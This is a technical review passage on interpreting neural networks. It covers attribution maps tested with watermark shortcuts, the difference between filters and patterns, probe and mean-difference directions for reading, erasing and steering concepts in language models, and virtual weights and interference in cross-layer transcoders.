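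Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, checked whether the method would also have highlighted a harmless watermark. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent white watermark over part of the image. In the second, 50% of each had the watermark, and in the third, none did. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table shows the AUROC.

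| Watermarks in training | Tested on 80% / 20% | Tested on 50% / 50% | Tested on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| 50% of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first group of networks had clearly learned the shortcut, since they did much worse when the watermark was no longer informative. The second group had learned to handle watermarks without using them to tell cats from dogs.

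The researchers then computed attributions for the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole picture, so a ratio of 1 means nothing special. These are the ratios for pictures with the watermark, averaged over cats and dogs:

| Method | Trained on 80% / 20% | Trained on 50% / 50% | Trained on none |
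|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Relevance propagation (ε) | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Relevance propagation (αβ) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter, no network | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Without the watermark, the same pixels had ratios of about 1.0 to 1.2. For the first two groups of networks, whether the picture had a watermark explained 61–70% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the network had learned the shortcut explained only 2–3%.

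Integrated gradients gives a ratio of 1.8 for the network with the shortcut and 1.7 for the one without it. An engineer who inspects one network has only one of these columns, so a ratio of 1.8 would look like proof of a shortcut. The 2019 finding was correct, but these results suggest that the same map could have appeared if the watermark had been equally common in both classes. Testing the network on pictures where the watermark is uninformative is a much better check, because the AUROC then falls from 0.92 to 0.79, but someone has to suspect the watermark first. A map can still suggest what to suspect, as long as nobody treats it as proof.

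The highest ratios came from networks that had never seen a watermark in training. Clark and colleagues take this as evidence that attributions follow whatever stands out in an image. But the attributions may be partly correct for those networks. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the test set with 80% and 20%, so the watermark did influence their outputs.

Part of the effect comes from the baseline, which was zero (black) for integrated gradients and gradient SHAP. A white watermark is far from black, so its pixels tend to get high scores. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that zero stood for white. The pictures looked the same and the networks were just as accurate, but the watermark now lowered the ratio for gradient SHAP and the ε version of relevance propagation. It did the same for integrated gradients, except in networks trained without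 watermarks.

Deconvolution, which passes a modified gradient backwards without multiplying by the input, gave the watermark a higher ratio under both encodings. The plain gradient was not among the five methods, so the experiment doesn't show how well ordinary saliency maps would have done.

A second study altered the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. When darkness was correlated with animals and brightness with vehicles, networks again learned the shortcut, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data. Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whether or not the network had learned the shortcut. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance in altered pictures only when the network had learned the shortcut.

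Both studies used one basic network design and default settings for the methods. The researchers also didn't control for the animals and vehicles themselves, which may have received at least as much importance as the watermark.

### Patterns inside a network

In brain decoding, researchers correct a linear model's weights with the covariance of the data to get a pattern. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) applies the same correction to every neuron of a deep network. A neuron computes y = w·x from the outputs x of the layer below, so its weights w are a filter, and its pattern is Cov(x, y)/Var(y).

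ReLUs complicate this. A neuron passes on only positive values of y, so its weights need to cancel disturbances only for inputs that make y positive. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimated one pattern for inputs with positive y and another for the rest. They used the first, a₊, in two methods:

- PatternNet computes the gradient in the usual way, from the output back to the image, but replaces each neuron's weights w with a₊. The result is an estimate of the signal that the network detected.
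- PatternAttribution replaces w with the product of w and a₊, entry by entry, to show how much each part of the signal contributed to the output.

They tested the idea on VGG-16, a close relative of VGG19. They removed each neuron's estimated signal from its input and checked how well a linear model could still predict the neuron's output from what was left. If the estimate is good, the prediction should be poor. The weights worked fairly well as an estimate in the first layer, but in higher layers they were hardly better than random directions. The patterns did much better throughout. This is the most direct evidence that the difference between filter and pattern matters in real image networks.

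In another test, the researchers covered small patches of each picture in order of importance. The network's confidence fell fastest when they used PatternAttribution's ranking. This is weaker support, because a method can also score well on removal tests by highlighting suppressors.

However, PatternNet corrects each neuron separately, by relating its input to its output, and thousands of these corrections are not guaranteed to add up to a map of what is associated with the class. Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternNet and PatternAttribution showed weaknesses on the nonlinear problems in XAI-TRIS.

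### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues apply the correction once, to a linear approximation of the whole network near one image. Their method, PatternLocal, has four steps:

- Simplify the images if necessary, for example by dividing them into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels.
- Fit a linear surrogate to the network around the image, as LIME does, and take its weights w.
- Give each training image a weight that is larger the closer it is to the image being explained.
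- Using these weighted images, compute a = Cov(x, w·x) / (Var(w·x) + λ), where λ is a penalty that stabilises the result.

The last step is to compute the linear pattern from local data, using the surrogate's output instead of the true label. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that a pattern computed from the label would explain the task rather than the network.

In the example with two signals and a disturbance, the gradient at s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1 was (−1, 1, 2). Multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the features gives (−1, 1, 0), so the disturbance disappears. Gjølbye and colleagues present a proof that this holds for any local weighting that depends only on distance. But they use the covariance of the whole dataset, and restricting the data to a neighbourhood changes the covariance.

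The size of the neighbourhood turns out to matter a great deal. Suppose the two signals and the disturbance all have a standard deviation of 1, and the weighting is a bell curve around the input:

| Width of the bell curve | Result, scaled so that x₂ gets 1 |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | (−1, 1, 2) |
| 1 | (−1, 1, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 1, 0.2) |
| Unlimited | (−1, 1, 0) |

In a very small neighbourhood, the features vary equally in all directions, so the pattern is the same as the gradient. A wide neighbourhood removes the suppressor, but the data are no longer local, and if the network is complicated, they may include images that the surrogate describes badly.

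Gjølbye and colleagues chose the width by trying up to 200 combinations of settings and keeping the one whose maps came closest to the known right answers on validation images. They tuned LIME the same way, but LIME had one setting to adjust and PatternLocal had four. Several other methods, including the plain gradient, had none. Outside a benchmark, users have no known right answers to tune against, so the results show what PatternLocal can achieve with good settings rather than what users should expect.

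With this tuning, PatternLocal clearly beat all the other methods on the XOR problem. For shapes in random positions, it also clearly beat them on independent noise, but on smoothed noise it was no better than edge filters, and sometimes worse. On small XOR images, increasing the share of smoothed noise made every other method worse, while PatternLocal remained stable, as one would expect if it removes suppressors.

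The results were less clear on brain scans with artificial lesions, where a network had to distinguish round lesions from irregular ones. The table gives the earth mover's distance from the correct map (lower is better) and the share of importance that fell on the lesions.

| | Distance, whole map | Share on lesions | Distance, only scores above 0.9 | Share on lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 3% | 0.102 | 17% |
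| LIME | 0.171 | 3% | 0.196 | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 11% | 0.166 | 46% |

Across the whole map, PatternLocal did worse than all the gradient-based methods. Gjølbye and colleagues consider it more realistic to compare only the highest scores, because people often look only at the most important areas. In that comparison, PatternLocal had the smallest distance of any method, but integrated gradients placed a larger share of its importance on the lesions, although this share varied greatly from scan to scan. Superpixels put PatternLocal at a disadvantage because a patch that contains part of a lesion usually contains healthy tissue too.

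PatternLocal needs training images that resemble the one being explained, which may be unavailable for privacy reasons. It also needs the images to line up, so that a given pixel or patch means roughly the same thing in each. Brain scans meet this condition fairly well. In ordinary photographs, a dog's ear can be anywhere, and Gjølbye and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail on such images. A watermark in a fixed position would be an easier target, but they didn't test whether PatternLocal can distinguish a network that uses the watermark as a shortcut from one that doesn't.

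## Probe weights in language models

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions there that correspond to concepts, such as whether a statement is true.

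Training a linear probe is one way to find a direction. A researcher runs the model on true and false statements, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to predict the labels. The probe has one weight per activation, so its weights define a direction, which is easy to mistake for the direction in which the model represents truth. Some researchers then use it for steering, which means changing what the model writes by adding a vector to its activations as it generates text. Steering replaces the activations h with h + a·v, where v is the direction and a is the strength.

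A probe's weights are a filter, in the sense used in brain decoding, while the difference between the average activations of the two classes is a pattern. If the activations have the same covariance matrix Σ within each class, the best filter is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

as for the two-feature classifier, which has weights of (1, 2) and a mean difference of (3, 0). With unlimited data, logistic regression finds this direction too, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth*.

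In language models, the directions of a probe's weights and its pattern can differ greatly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The median cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.45 for the two-feature classifier. The directions of the pattern and the mean difference were almost identical, with a median cosine of 0.99.

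### Reading a concept

For detecting a concept, the filter is the right choice in theory, and experiments mostly support it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts in which the developer's instructions contradict the user's, for example when one requires a structured data format and the other plain prose. Probes were trained on Llama-3.1-8B to predict which side the model would follow. At its best layer, the filter from the formula above was right 97% of the time, and the mean difference 81%. The mean difference was therefore barely better than a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the instructions, which was right 80% of the time.

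The filter's advantage depends on the noise covariance staying the same. If the covariance between the two noises is +0.30 in new data instead of −0.30, adding 2x₂ amplifies the noise in x₁, and the two-feature classifier's accuracy falls from 99.0% to 81.4%. A classifier that uses only the mean difference, and therefore only x₁, is still right 93.1% of the time. Marks and Tegmark therefore used the inverse covariance only to classify statements from the dataset they had trained on, and used the plain mean difference for other datasets. In the larger models they tested, this worked about as well as logistic regression.

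The mean difference can also be enough when the test data resemble the training data. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers in 11 models. They first reduced the activations to two to eight dimensions chosen to covary with correctness. In that space, classifying each answer by the nearer class average worked about as well as a trained probe. Neither method generalized well to new datasets. Probes trained on one set of questions were close to chance on others (an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66), and only training on several datasets together helped much.

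"Reading" can also mean finding out how a concept appears in the activations, and the filter is a poor guide to that. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) showed this for image classifiers. Researchers had been using the weights of linear classifiers as "concept activation vectors", directions meant to represent concepts such as a plaster on the skin. Pahde and colleagues replaced these weights with patterns, which for a yes-or-no concept are mean differences.

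The researchers added artificial timestamps to pictures of skin lesions so they could measure how the activations changed when only the timestamp did. They used this change as the true direction, and made similar pairs for hand X-rays and drawings of birds. In all three datasets and at every convolutional layer of the network, the pattern was closer to the true direction, but the filter separated the two groups better.

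They also point out that filters, like regression weights, depend on the units. If the activation that carries the signal becomes 1,000 times larger, its weight shrinks by the same factor and the filter points mostly toward other activations, but the pattern still points toward the signal.

### Removing a concept

Researchers may want to delete a concept, such as a person's gender, from a model's activations, either to stop the model from using it or to see how the model behaves without it. The obvious method is to project out a direction by subtracting each activation vector's component along it.

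Projecting out the filter (1, 2) in the two-feature example leaves only the position along the perpendicular direction, 2x₁ − x₂. This quantity has class averages of ±3 and a variance of 4 × 1.02 + 4 × 0.30 + 0.15 = 5.43. Each average is 1.29 standard deviations from the boundary, so a new classifier is right 90% of the time. The old probe would give every case the same score, so a researcher who tested only that probe would wrongly conclude that the concept was gone.

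Projecting out the pattern (1, 0) leaves only x₂, and any classifier is reduced to guessing.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) extends this beyond two features. It proves that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a concept exactly when all classes have the same average activations. "Learn nothing" means that no linear classifier achieves a lower loss than one that ignores the activations, for logistic regression's loss or any other convex loss. To hide a yes-or-no concept from linear classifiers, it is therefore necessary and sufficient to remove the mean difference. Removing the filter does not remove the mean difference unless the two directions coincide.

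Many projections remove the mean difference, and the LEACE method picks the one that changes the activations least on average. It uses both directions: it measures the concept with the filter and subtracts along the pattern. In the two-feature example,

new x = x − (x₁ + 2x₂) × (1, 0) = (−2x₂, x₂).

This replaces x₁ with −2x₂, the best estimate of the disturbance in x₁ from x₂. Setting x₁ to zero would also erase the class, but would unnecessarily remove that disturbance. The average squared change is 2.67 with LEACE and 3.27 with the plain projection. Earlier work assumed that the projection should be perpendicular.

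The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and only in the sense just defined. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the classes well when their averages are equal. Suppose a score is always 0 in one class, while in the other it is 1 in nine cases out of ten and −9 in the tenth. Both averages are 0, yet a random member of the second class outranks a random member of the first 90% of the time. Logistic regression would not find this score, because the rare −9 would add too much to its loss, but someone could use the score by choosing the threshold by hand.

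### Pushing along each direction

In the two-feature example, turning a typical member of class −1 into a typical member of class +1 requires raising x₁ by 3 and leaving x₂ unchanged. A push along the pattern does this, but a push along the filter that raises x₁ by 3 also raises x₂ by 6, or about 15 of its standard deviations, so the result is unlike any case in either class. After a similar push in a language model, the later layers would have to process activations they never encountered in training.

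A much smaller push can raise the probe's score by the same amount. Adding (0.6, 1.2) raises x₁ + 2x₂ by 3, as the full mean difference does, but moves x₁ only a fifth as far. Later layers will hardly respond if they use x₁, but will respond fully if they compute x₁ + 2x₂. In the latter case, the filter is the most efficient direction to push in, because it is the gradient of that score. The best steering direction therefore depends on how the rest of the network uses the activations, and can't be determined from the algebra alone.

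In an early test, Marks and Tegmark prompted LLaMA-2 models to label statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" as TRUE or FALSE. They added a truth direction, learned from other statements, to the model's activations before it produced the label. The effect is scaled so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones.

With directions learned from statements about cities, the logistic probe had an effect of 0.13 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and the mean difference had an effect of 0.77. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the effects were 0.55 for the logistic probe and 0.58 for the mean difference. When the task was to make true statements look false, the logistic probe had the larger effect in the 70-billion-parameter model, at 0.99 against 0.89 for the mean difference.

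The comparison's setup favoured the mean difference, though. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push so that it raised an average false statement's score, on the probe the push came from, to that of an average true one. The filter needs a shorter push to do this, as the small push of (0.6, 1.2) shows, so some of the mean difference's advantage may have come from its longer push.

### Directions between the filter and the mean difference

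In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, addressed this problem and also tested directions between the two ends. Their family of directions is

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is zero, this is the filter, and as λ grows it turns towards the mean difference. They measure λ in units of τ, the average variance of an activation within a class. In the two-feature example, τ is 0.585 and the family looks like this:

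| λ | Direction | Accuracy as a probe | Shift in x₂ when x₁ rises by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 99.0% | 15.5 standard deviations |
| τ | (1, 0.41) | 95.3% | 3.2 standard deviations |
| 10τ | (1, 0.05) | 93.4% | 0.4 standard deviations |
| Unlimited | (1, 0) | 93.1% | 0 |

The researchers had fewer examples than real activations have dimensions, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse and the best probe needs a λ above zero.

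To compare pushes fairly, Sadeghi and Becker set the strength of each direction's push so that all the directions had the same small side effect. They measured the side effect as the change in the model's next-token probabilities on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and the two main concepts were truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the model's probability of the true answer to a question relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive over negative words after a prompt containing the start of a restaurant or shop review, followed by "Overall, the experience was".

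In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe had λ near τ and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best steering directions were always closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. The table shows steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. The probe and the steering prompt used somewhat different texts in the main test and more closely matched texts in a second test.

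| | λ = τ, main test | λ = τ, matched texts | Best direction, main test | Best direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

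For truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen, the direction at τ works well as a probe but poorly for steering. Sadeghi and Becker can largely predict this from geometry. Near the probe end, the direction's cosine with the mean difference is only 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allows a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which is too little to offset the poor alignment.

The sentiment results look like an exception in the main test, where intermediate directions beat the mean difference by 27% to 56%. With matched texts, this gain disappears in two of the three models. By contrast, for truthfulness in Gemma, even the direction at τ steers better than the mean difference when the texts are matched, mainly because the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect when the researchers dropped an instruction from the prompt. The best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best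 probe was, but the mean difference itself was a poor choice in this case.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, and the order held in 59 of 60 cases. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer at all. They also tried rotating the activations instead of adding a vector. In four of six cases they could compare the directions at the same level of side effects, and the order held in all four.

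The two kinds of direction differed less on a third concept, "unknown". On trivia questions, steering towards it was meant to make the models say "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. On errors where a model's answers varied between attempts, steering with the mean difference raised the rate of "I don't know" by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering with a direction chosen for probing raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so the two worked about equally well in Qwen and Gemma.

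One can also use both directions, as LEACE does. Sadeghi and Becker used the probe to pick out doubtful questions and pushed along the mean difference only on those. For the same loss of correct answers, they got more of the desired abstentions: 29 points instead of 25 in LLaMA, 25 instead of 12 in Qwen, and 17 instead of 15 in Gemma.

The probes in this study come from a formula, and Sadeghi and Becker caution that the results may not carry over to probes trained in the usual way. Equal side effects on Wikipedia sentences also don't guarantee equal disruption on the task.

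### When the mean difference fails to steer

The mean difference can be unreliable even when it outperforms the filter. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested it on Llama 2 7B with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. On average it moved the model in the intended direction, but it made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

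Two measurements predicted where steering would work. The first was whether the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed the same way as their average. If half the pairs differ by (1, 3) and half by (1, −3), the mean difference is (1, 0), which points in neither direction. The second was how cleanly the two classes separated along the mean difference. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) confirms that separation predicts success across several families of models, but acknowledges that this is only a correlation. In a longer thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) suggests that steering fails when no single direction approximates the behaviour well.

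*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to make a model answer correctly more often by pushing along seven directions, including a probe's weights and the mean difference. The outputs changed, but in these small tests none of the directions consistently raised the success rate on new questions.

Successful steering also doesn't prove that a direction represents the intended concept. Marks and Tegmark computed a mean difference between texts that contained no factual claims and differed only in whether the last token was likely or unlikely. Steering the 13-billion-parameter model with this direction made false statements look true with an effect of 0.70, almost as large as the effect of the direction computed from true and false statements about cities. True statements tend to be more predictable than false ones, and a mean difference includes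 everything that differs between the two groups.

### Learned directions that do steer

Some probe weights steer well enough to be useful. Cho and colleagues added a logistic probe's weights to the activations of Qwen2-7B while it answered questions that invite common misconceptions. Its error rate was 56% without steering, 52% with the strongest steering towards "correct", and 61% with the strongest steering the other way. Adding random directions changed the error rate by less than a percentage point. Five other models gave similar results. Cho and colleagues penalised large weights when they trained the probe, which may have helped because it tends to turn the weights towards the mean difference.

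Balp-Straffon and colleagues achieved a larger effect by averaging probes. On four of their conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer's instructions in 13% of its coherent answers. They trained a separate logistic probe for each conflict. None of the four probes raised the figure above 26%, but their average raised it to 53%. This is probably because each probe has weights that cancel noise particular to its own conflict, and averaging weakens those weights while keeping what the probes share. The filter from the formula, which separated the two outcomes best at that layer, reached only 16% and caused refusals and repetition.

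Neither study also steered with the mean difference, so they show that learned weights can work, but not that they work better. Sadeghi and Becker's advice to test a probe before reusing it for steering is sound, and the failures on Llama 2 suggest that the mean difference needs equally careful testing. The mean difference is the better first choice for steering, though the evidence comes from only a few models and concepts. The case for using it to remove a concept is much stronger, because a proof covers every linear classifier trained with a convex loss. For detecting a concept, the filter is the better choice as long as the new texts resemble the ones it was trained on.

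## Connection weights between features in language models

A language model has billions of weights of its own, besides those of any probe that researchers train separately. Some researchers hope to learn how the model works by reading its weights, much as one reads a linear model. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025), therefore rewrites language models in terms of learned features. These features are units inside the model rather than inputs such as links in an email. Ideally, each responds to one recognisable concept, such as the word "digital" or a sum that ends in 5.

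### A model that is linear for one prompt

Each layer of a language model reads from a shared list of numbers called the residual stream and adds its results back to that list. Within a layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token.

Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features has an encoder, the direction in the residual stream that the feature responds to, and decoders, the directions it writes to at its own and later layers. A feature's activation is the match between its encoder and the residual stream if that match exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. They trained the transcoder to reproduce the MLPs' outputs with few active features. The largest transcoder for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million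 features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

With the transcoder in place of the MLPs, an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as before on only about half of a set of test prompts. To study a single prompt more accurately, the researchers make three changes:

- They add the transcoder's error back to each MLP output, so that every number matches the original model.
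- They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one.
- They freeze the normalisation factors, by which the model divides the residual stream to control its size.

Between one feature's output and a later feature's input, the model now only multiplies by constants and adds. The input to a target feature t is therefore

h_t = Σ_s a_s × w_(s→t),

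where a_s is the activation of source s, and w_(s→t) is the rate at which h_t changes with a_s. The sources also include the prompt's tokens and the errors. Each product a_s × w_(s→t) is an exact contribution, as in a linear model with a baseline of zero.

The contributions form a graph that researchers can follow from the prompt to the answer. For "36+59=", features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of the features for the final 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9. But reversing those for the final 9 gave 91, rather than the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6.

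Other researchers have since used the method to study planning, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), and models that also process images, in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

The contributions are exact only inside the replacement model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the agreement got worse in later layers. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* argues that rewarding transcoders for having few active features encourages them to skip intermediate steps that the original model performs. Freezing attention also leaves out part of the explanation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model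 attended to that word.

### Virtual weights and interference

The weight w_(s→t) changes from prompt to prompt because it includes paths through attention. The direct path through the residual stream always has the same weight, called the virtual weight:

V_st = (sum of the decoders of s for the layers before t) · (encoder of t).

The virtual weight from feature s to feature t is large if s writes in the direction that t responds to, zero if the two directions are perpendicular, and negative if they are opposed. A table of all virtual weights would describe the direct connections for every prompt at once. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which also works from weights, notes that weights show every channel the model permits, while a graph for one prompt shows only the channels the model uses on that prompt.

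Many of the connections that the weights permit between features are side effects of limited space. A residual stream with a few thousand dimensions has only a few thousand mutually perpendicular directions, so millions of features have to overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies this in small networks that pass many features through few dimensions. In one case, the features end up arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

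Suppose five features are spaced evenly around a circle, and the network only has to copy each one. The ideal weight is 1 from each feature to itself and 0 to the others. But the angles between the features produce virtual weights of cos 72° = 0.31 from each feature to its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 to the other two.

The network can cancel the effect of these unwanted weights with a threshold. If only feature 1 is active, with an activation of 1, the five features receive inputs of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only feature 1, at 0.69. If only the two neighbours of feature 1 are active, each at 1, feature 1 receives 0.62 and wrongly ends up at 0.31. Such errors are rare if features are seldom active together, so removing the weights that cause them would barely reduce the training loss.

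Two features that are never active together on real text can have a large virtual weight between them just because their directions overlap. Ameisen and colleagues call this problem interference.

This failure differs from noise cancellation. In the two-feature classifier, the weight on the noise feature affects nearly every decision and prevents most of the errors. Removing an interference weight, by contrast, changes almost nothing or slightly improves the predictions. The interference weight is a real property of the network, but it rarely has an effect on inputs from the data.

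### Correcting for joint activation

One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often, and how strongly, the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues give two versions, where E is the average over many tokens:

- Expected residual attribution (ERA) is E[1(a_t > 0) × a_s] × V_st. The term 1(a_t > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise, so ERA is the average direct contribution of s to t, counting only tokens where t is active. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, had already used this measure.
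- Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) is (E[a_t × a_s] / E[a_t]) × V_st. It gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, because weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main concept.

For example, suppose that in 1,000 tokens of text, the target "say a game name" has an activation of 4 on 20 tokens and 0.5 on another 40. Three source features each have an activation of 2 when active. "Football" is active on the 20 tokens where the target's activation is 4, "comma" on 30 of the 40 where it is 0.5, and "chemistry" on 100 tokens, including only one of those 40.

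| Source | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.80 | 0.0016 | 0.008 |
| Football | 0.30 | 0.012 | 0.48 |
| Comma | 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.075 |

For football, the sum of a_t × a_s is 20 × 4 × 2 = 160, and the sum of a_t is 20 × 4 + 40 × 0.5 = 100. TWERA is therefore 1.6 × 0.30 = 0.48. Chemistry has the largest virtual weight but comes last on both corrected measures. On 99 of its 100 tokens, its contribution of 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 does not bring the target above its threshold, so it has no effect. Comma ranks slightly above football on ERA but below it on TWERA.

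Ameisen and colleagues tried the correction on a real "say a game name" feature in the 18-layer model. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. When they ranked the connections by TWERA instead, many more of the top ones made sense. Another "say a game name" feature and one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated features dropped off the list.

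This is weak evidence for the correction, because it concerns a single feature and because features that are often active together tend to look related to a human reader. A ranking based on joint activation might therefore look sensible even if the virtual weights were random.

A broader check supports the diagnosis of interference, though not the remedy. The researchers took 1,000 features from the 18-layer model and checked which were active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. They caution that the sample may have missed the few tokens where these connections matter.

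Another way to avoid interference is to study a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the remaining virtual weights were interpretable without correction. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" connected to features for answers ending in 5.

### What the correction misses

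Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights have a high TWERA, so the correction does more than remove interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that TWERA is unreliable as a weight-based method because it depends on the dataset and can differ greatly from the original weights.

Some of that difference may be an improvement, though, because the scale of a feature's activations is arbitrary. If you double a feature's activations and halve its decoders, the model computes the same thing, but all the feature's outgoing virtual weights are halved. TWERA multiplies the weight by the source's activation, so the choice of scale cancels out when you compare the sources of a single target.

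A more serious problem is that ERA and TWERA can miss inhibition. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. When the suppression works, the two kinds of feature are never active together, so both measures are zero even though the connection determines whether the model answers. The measures also leave out every effect that passes through attention.

Drori (2025), in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, tried to prevent interference during training by learning which virtual weights to set to zero. The remaining weights can be negative, so the method can keep inhibition. In tests on Pythia-70m, a small language model, reconstruction was poor and many features never became active. With about 100 connections per feature, many seemed interpretable, but Drori doubted that they offered much more insight than the largest virtual weights of an ordinary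 transcoder.

### Testing weights by their effect on the loss

A stricter test is to remove a weight and see whether the model's predictions get worse. Olah and colleagues used this test on a toy network that passed 128 features through 16 dimensions. Real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, rebuilt this toy network with a small change and compared ways of ranking its weights. A version of integrated gradients and a ranking learned by training on the loss both did far better than ERA and TWERA. Keeping only the weights that the learned ranking put highest gave a lower loss than keeping them all. The comparison favours the learned ranking because it was trained for this purpose, but the gradient method was the best at recovering the true connections.

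In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found a clear case of interference in a trained one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. For the token "IN", the largest virtual weight on the direct path to the output raises the score of "utions" as the next token. In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so any probability that this weight adds to "utions" makes the predictions worse. The path runs directly from one token to another, so an imperfect transcoder cannot have caused the interference.

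Output scores have no threshold, so this weight has an effect whenever "IN" appears, but the effect is tiny because other paths push "utions" down. Turner and colleagues measure a weight's effect on the output probabilities, which they call its effectiveness. For a weight V that leads directly to an output token, it is

½ × V² × E[s² × p(1 − p)],

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability of the output token. If s is 1 in both cases, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million is about 18,000 times less effective than a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 20%. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removed "utions" from the top and left plausible continuations in capital letters.

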